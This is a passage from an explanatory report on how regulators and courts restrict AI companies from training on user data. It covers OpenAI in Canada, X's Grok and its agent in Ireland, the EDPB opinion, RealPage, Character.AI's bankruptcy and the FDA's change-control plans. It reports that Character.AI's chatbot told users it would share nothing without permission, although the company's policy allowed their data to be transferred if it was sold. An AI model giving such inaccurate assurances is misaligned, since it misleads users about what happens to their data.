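| Office | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Federal | All the breaches are resolved, provided OpenAI keeps its commitments |
| Quebec | Access, correction and deletion are conditionally resolved; consent and data retention are not |
| British Columbia and Alberta | OpenAI's measures do not cure the lack of consent for data it collected from the web |

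Quebec's commission also recommended that OpenAI stop using chats for training unless the user opts in. The offices were less strict about learning from conversations than about collecting data from the web. According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, they accepted that training on a limited share of chats could be proportionate if the company removed identifiers and let users opt out.

OpenAI promised to tell users more clearly that it may review their chats and train on them, including through a notice to people who use ChatGPT without signing in. It also promised easier access to personal data, controls to keep retired datasets out of model development, and a test of added protection for the children of public figures. It will report to the offices every quarter until it has done all of this. None of these commitments requires OpenAI to remove anything from a model's weights. OpenAI had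 already retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but retiring a model takes it out of service without necessarily destroying it.

The federal office called its approach pragmatic and flexible. Scassa, in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, compares this approach to "you can't always get what you want", though she sees real value in its focus on getting companies to change. The federal office can only make recommendations, whereas the three provincial offices can issue binding orders, according to a footnote in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026-IR-01* (2026). Quebec's commission has said it will consider how OpenAI carries out the recommendations before deciding whether to investigate further or issue an order.

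## Enforcement cases and the precedents they set

Canada's commissioners accepted promises about OpenAI's future conduct and did not require changes to its models. European regulators have mostly obtained promises too. The longest-running example is in Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission has confronted the social media platform X three times over AI training, mainly for its chatbot, Grok. The Irish regulator leads for the European Union because X's European headquarters are in Dublin.

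### X's public posts

X began training Grok on its European users' public posts on 7 May 2024 but did not start offering them a way to refuse until 16 July, ten weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *X Stops Using Some EU User Posts for AI Training*, which draws on Reuters. The setting that allowed training was on by default. The Independent's *Irish watchdog welcomes suspension of processing X posts for AI training* reports that users were outraged when they found it, and that the Commission said X's decision had surprised it. Yet X told Euronews (2024) that it had been working with the Commission on Grok since the previous year. Users noticed the training because X had added a setting for it, and they would have had little to notice if X had not.

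In August, the Commission applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data. No lead regulator in the EU had done this before. X objected that the order would apply to every AI model it used and might hamper its efforts to keep the platform safe. On 8 August, before the court had ruled, X gave it an undertaking, or formal promise, to stop using the data.

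Accounts differ on how much X gave up. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reported that X had temporarily stopped training any of its AI systems on European users' personal data. Reuters' *X agrees to not use some EU user data to train AI* reported that X had stopped using only the data it collected before users could refuse. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) supports the narrower reading, because it mentions only public posts that X processed between 7 May and 1 August.

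On 4 September, the court struck out the case without deciding it. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced only that X would permanently keep to the August terms, which covered about twelve weeks of posts. The published terms do not mention people's interactions with Grok, which X had also wanted to use, according to The Independent. The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X* described the agreement more broadly, reporting that X would permanently stop using European users' data for Grok.

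At an urgent hearing in August, before X had filed its full defence, Ms Justice Reynolds said X had accepted that certain safeguards were necessary but had introduced them months after it started using the posts. She also said X was using data from that period for training, though she was unsure which version of Grok was involved. Neither of the Commission's announcements mentions an outside inspection of X's training data or requires X to withdraw or retrain a model that had already learned from the posts. If Monday's customer had complained about her phone company on X in June 2024, X would have had to stop training on her post, but could apparently have kept a model that had learned from it.

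Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, thought the Commission had avoided the main issue. According to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*, he said the court papers were not public. He understood from the hearing that the Commission had complained about weak safeguards and poor cooperation but had not questioned whether the training itself was legal. noyb filed its own complaints to raise that question.

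In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used European users' public posts to train the Grok models, and whether it had been open about doing so. Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data* pointed out that the Commission had not explained why it now suspected a breach. Part of the reason may be that the 2024 undertaking was narrow and did not settle whether X could train on posts made after 1 August. Unlike the court case, the inquiry can end in a ruling on the law and a fine.

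### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

On the day the court case ended, the Irish regulator requested an opinion on AI models in general from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. It asked how far companies process personal data at each stage of training and using a model, and how authorities should judge the legal basis for that processing. The Board replied in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

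According to the Board, a developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that there is only an insignificant chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, or of the model revealing such data in response to ordinary questions. Authorities should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

The opinion also covers "legitimate interests", the legal basis that companies usually rely on when they train without consent. An authority asks whether the company's interest is lawful and clearly described, whether it needs this personal data to pursue that interest, and whether the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. That balance depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect. A person who posts publicly on a platform that clearly announces AI training has more reason to expect it than a customer who gives her address to activate a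 SIM card. Safeguards such as an easy opt-out can also affect the balance, so the Board did not rule out training on users' data without their consent.

The Board treats an unlawfully trained model differently depending on whether it still contains personal data. If it does, and the company that trained it also uses it, the authority has to decide case by case whether the original breach makes that use unlawful too. Another company that adopts the model should check how the developer trained it. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. A company could therefore break the rules in training and keep much of the benefit. It might still be fined, and the Board accepts that authorities may order it to erase the data or, where proportionate, the model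 itself.

### What the Grok Bot agent collected

The 2024 case and the 2025 inquiry concerned text that people had chosen to publish. In late October 2026, X began training its models on "third-party data" from its AI agent, Grok Bot. This includes data such as holiday photos that someone sends to a friend who uses the agent, as well as personal information that the agent finds on the internet, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X model training on data from AI agent*, which relays a report by Politico Europe.

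Data protection commissioner Dale Sunderland told Politico that the regulator had asked X to stop using this data for training and that X had confirmed it had done so. X's confirmation is the evidence that the practice stopped, and the Commission said it was still establishing what had happened. Sunderland's remarks do not explain how the Commission learned of the practice. X did not respond to Politico's request for comment. Sunderland wanted regulators to examine whether companies could lawfully train models on what agents collected, though he did not object to agents themselves.

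An opt-out gives little protection to people who don't use the agent themselves. If a customer connects an agent to her email, it may read messages from her sister, who has no account with the agent's provider and so no setting to change. Gerke adds in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that giving an agent material for a task does not automatically permit its provider to use personal data in that material to develop a model. The suspension, as both reports describe it, does not cover what the agent learns about its own user.

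On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission published its own account of its wider talks with technology companies, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), which names none of the companies. Several had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could access, but had now committed not to. The Commission stated that training on private communications does not comply with the Regulation, which it had never said about public posts. It also secured commitments from several companies on health data and other especially sensitive information, but the talks were continuing.

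These commitments concern changes to the weights. The statement does not bar an agent from saving a note about the sister's email and retrieving it a month later, although the Commission says it will keep examining other issues with agents.

The Data Protection Commission calls this kind of dealing with companies "supervision". Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which officials try to influence a product before it starts processing anyone's data. Early intervention helps with learning restrictions because a company that never trains on the messages has nothing to remove from its weights. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell which companies made promises or exactly what they promised. The Commission has said it will work to ensure that companies keep their promises and will take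 further action if necessary.

### RealPage and the age of training data

A learning restriction can also protect competition. The US company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and its models used confidential information from competing landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that it helped landlords avoid competing on price. In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement that included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing.

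The RealPage terms set different rules for using data to set rents and using it to train models. While running, the software may not use competitors' confidential information to determine rents. RealPage may train its models on confidential information only if the information is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.

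If a landlord signs a one-year lease in March 2026, RealPage's software cannot use that rent to recommend rents for the building across the street. RealPage can add the lease to its training data once the lease has ended and the information is old enough. By then the rent is a poor guide to a competitor's current prices, so an age limit makes sense for rents. It would protect a customer's address much less, because an address may stay the same for years. An age limit is at least easy to check, since an auditor can compare the date of each record with the date of the training run.

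RealPage also agreed to accept a court-appointed monitor to check that it complies. This is a clear improvement on the Irish arrangements with X, where the only public evidence of compliance is the company's own promise or confirmation. The monitor will still face the usual auditing problems, including the possibility that the company has left a training run out of its records.

### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

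Companies can go bankrupt after making promises about users' conversations. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, was in bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026. In *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, Smalley (2026) reports that it had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. Some were minors, and many conversations were sensitive.

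The Justice Department's office that oversees bankruptcies told the court that, when users asked, Character.AI's chatbot assured them it would share nothing without their explicit permission. However, the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked the company to document the earlier versions and how it had told users about the changes.

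The office wanted a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the judge, who can restrict or block the sale of user data. An ombudsman would look at whether the sale complies with the policy, any opt-outs and the law. The chatbot's assurance is difficult to use as evidence because users had good reason to believe it, but a language model's answers are not based on what its operator's lawyers have written. A court might treat the assurance as part of what the company told its customers, or it might look only at the written policy.

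Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology says a buyer would start under the old policy but could change its practices if customers agreed, perhaps in return for incentives. She wants customers to have to opt in before a company can sell their data. Names are easy to remove, but months of intimate conversation may identify someone without them.

AI developers have shown interest in the records of failed companies. Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employee data to train models. In the earlier bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the court appointed an ombudsman and in 2025 approved a sale to a non-profit that promised to honour the existing privacy policies. If a company has zero data retention, an administrator who takes it over has no conversations to sell.

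### What other regulators and courts must follow

None of the cases above has set a legal precedent on whether AI companies may learn from interactions. In the strict sense lawyers use, a precedent is a court decision that other courts have to follow.

| Outcome | Who has to obey it | What happens after a breach | What others can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's undertaking of 2024 | X | The court can punish X for contempt | The Commission is willing to go to court |
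| Commitments on agents, 2026 | The companies that made them | The Commission can start formal action | A public view that training on private messages is unlawful |
| The Board's opinion | No company directly | The Board can overrule an authority that departs from it | A common approach for authorities across the EU |
| RealPage's settlement, once the court approves it | RealPage | The court can punish RealPage for contempt | Wording for other settlements |
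| An order on the sale of Character.AI's data | The company and the buyer | The bankruptcy court can enforce it | An example that other judges may follow |

The Board's opinion has the widest reach, although it is not binding in itself. Under Article 65 of the Regulation, if a national authority does not follow such an opinion, another authority concerned or the European Commission can refer the matter to the Board, which can then issue a binding decision. The opinion leaves so much to the facts of each case that two authorities could follow it and reach different results.

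Under US law, a tenant who sues a landlord usually cannot use a settlement like RealPage's, reached before any testimony, as proof that the company broke competition law. The tenant still has to prove the case from the beginning.

A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice would be the strongest source for a rule that binds every company in the EU, because national courts have to follow its interpretation of the Regulation. In May 2025, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. It held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because users could object. The ruling came from expedited proceedings and concerned public posts, so it gives a company little help in defending the use of private messages.

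### From locked algorithms to change plans

Regulation of medical software in the United States once came close, in practice, to a ban on learning, although no statute prohibited it. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on the subject in April 2019, it had typically approved only "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input. A manufacturer generally needed a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a program that changed itself every week might have needed a new application every week.

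The paper proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in their original application and explain how they would make them safely. In February 2020, before Congress legislated, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff through an ultrasound scan of the heart, with such a plan.

In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the arrangement. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without a new application. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

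Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The company's plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner, test each version on 2,000 scans kept out of training, and release the version only if it still finds 95 per cent of the bleeds. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would need a new application. The guidance also lets a manufacturer propose automatic updates or a version adapted to one hospital, but the FDA has to approve the limits first.

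The near-ban therefore became a system of advance permission. Freezing the software had a drawback for patients, because a locked model may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different people. Manufacturers wanted to avoid repeated applications, and the FDA wanted patients to benefit from what software could learn in real use. The FDA could relax the restriction because it already reviewed these products individually and could ask for measurements of their accuracy. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act will assess their own plans, so copying the American exemption without a reviewer like the FDA would give weaker protection.

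Privacy rules may develop differently, because a customer who refused permission for training would still object even if the next model scored better.

### What a new prohibition might set off

If a large jurisdiction banned agents from reusing past interactions, other regulators might copy it, as they are documented to have done in the closely related field of rent software. In 2024, San Francisco banned landlords from using software that sets rents with competitors' confidential data. Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City adopted their own bans, and New York State passed a law in 2025. The Justice Department also included limits on confidential data in its settlements with the landlords Cortland and Greystar before it reached its agreement with RealPage.

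The evidence that regulators imitate one another on AI agents is weaker. *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, announced on 24 November that Meta had accepted voluntary monitoring and reporting for its agent, Muse. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes a joint letter of 16 November in which British regulators asked firms to engage with them early and to assess later product changes. This resembles the Irish approach, but neither document announces a ban on training. The British and Irish regulators were also responding to new agents that reached the market at about the same time, and they might have acted independently. Regulators can also copy decisions to permit training. The Cologne court noted that its view of Meta's training matched the Irish regulator's.

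Some restrictions have also loosened gradually through exceptions. Medical software is the fullest example, and China narrowed its consent rule for training between the draft and the final text. Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, then went ahead in May 2025 after adding notices and a simpler way to object. But the US children's privacy rule became stricter when the Federal Trade Commission required separate parental consent for disclosing data for AI training. A restriction seems most likely to soften when companies can offer a test or safeguard that addresses the original concern, and when waiting does visible harm.

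The claim that companies would move their learning to whatever route a rule leaves open is more conjectural. The opportunity exists, since an agent under the Irish commitments could keep notes on private messages without its weights being trained on them. Tablan and colleagues found that a frozen model can improve considerably by using notes. X also restricted its use of some posts in 2024 and turned to data from an agent in 2026, which fits the pattern. However, X had launched a new kind of product in the meantime and might have used the agent's data anyway. Companies already prefer stored memory to retraining for many purposes because it is cheaper and easier to change. To show that a prohibition caused a shift, researchers would need to find that agents' use of memory grew faster where the prohibition applied than where it did not.

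A prohibition could also favour companies that already hold data. If X's undertaking had applied to every platform, a company that had trained on users' posts before the ban could have kept its model, while a new competitor could not have built one the same way. RealPage's settlement lets it train on old leases, which a new company would not have. It is still conjecture that learning restrictions have had this effect in practice, but there is evidence from an earlier privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent for EU visitors, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative share.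 The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

There is also a good argument for the opposite result, that a ban would hurt the largest companies most because they receive the most new conversations every day. A small competitor could start from an open model and buy or commission its training data. The outcome probably depends on whether companies can keep the data and models they had before the ban. If they can, the ban protects the largest companies' lead, at least until the old data goes out of date. Requiring companies to delete the old data and retrain would remove more of that advantage, but the regulator would have to verify that they had done it.
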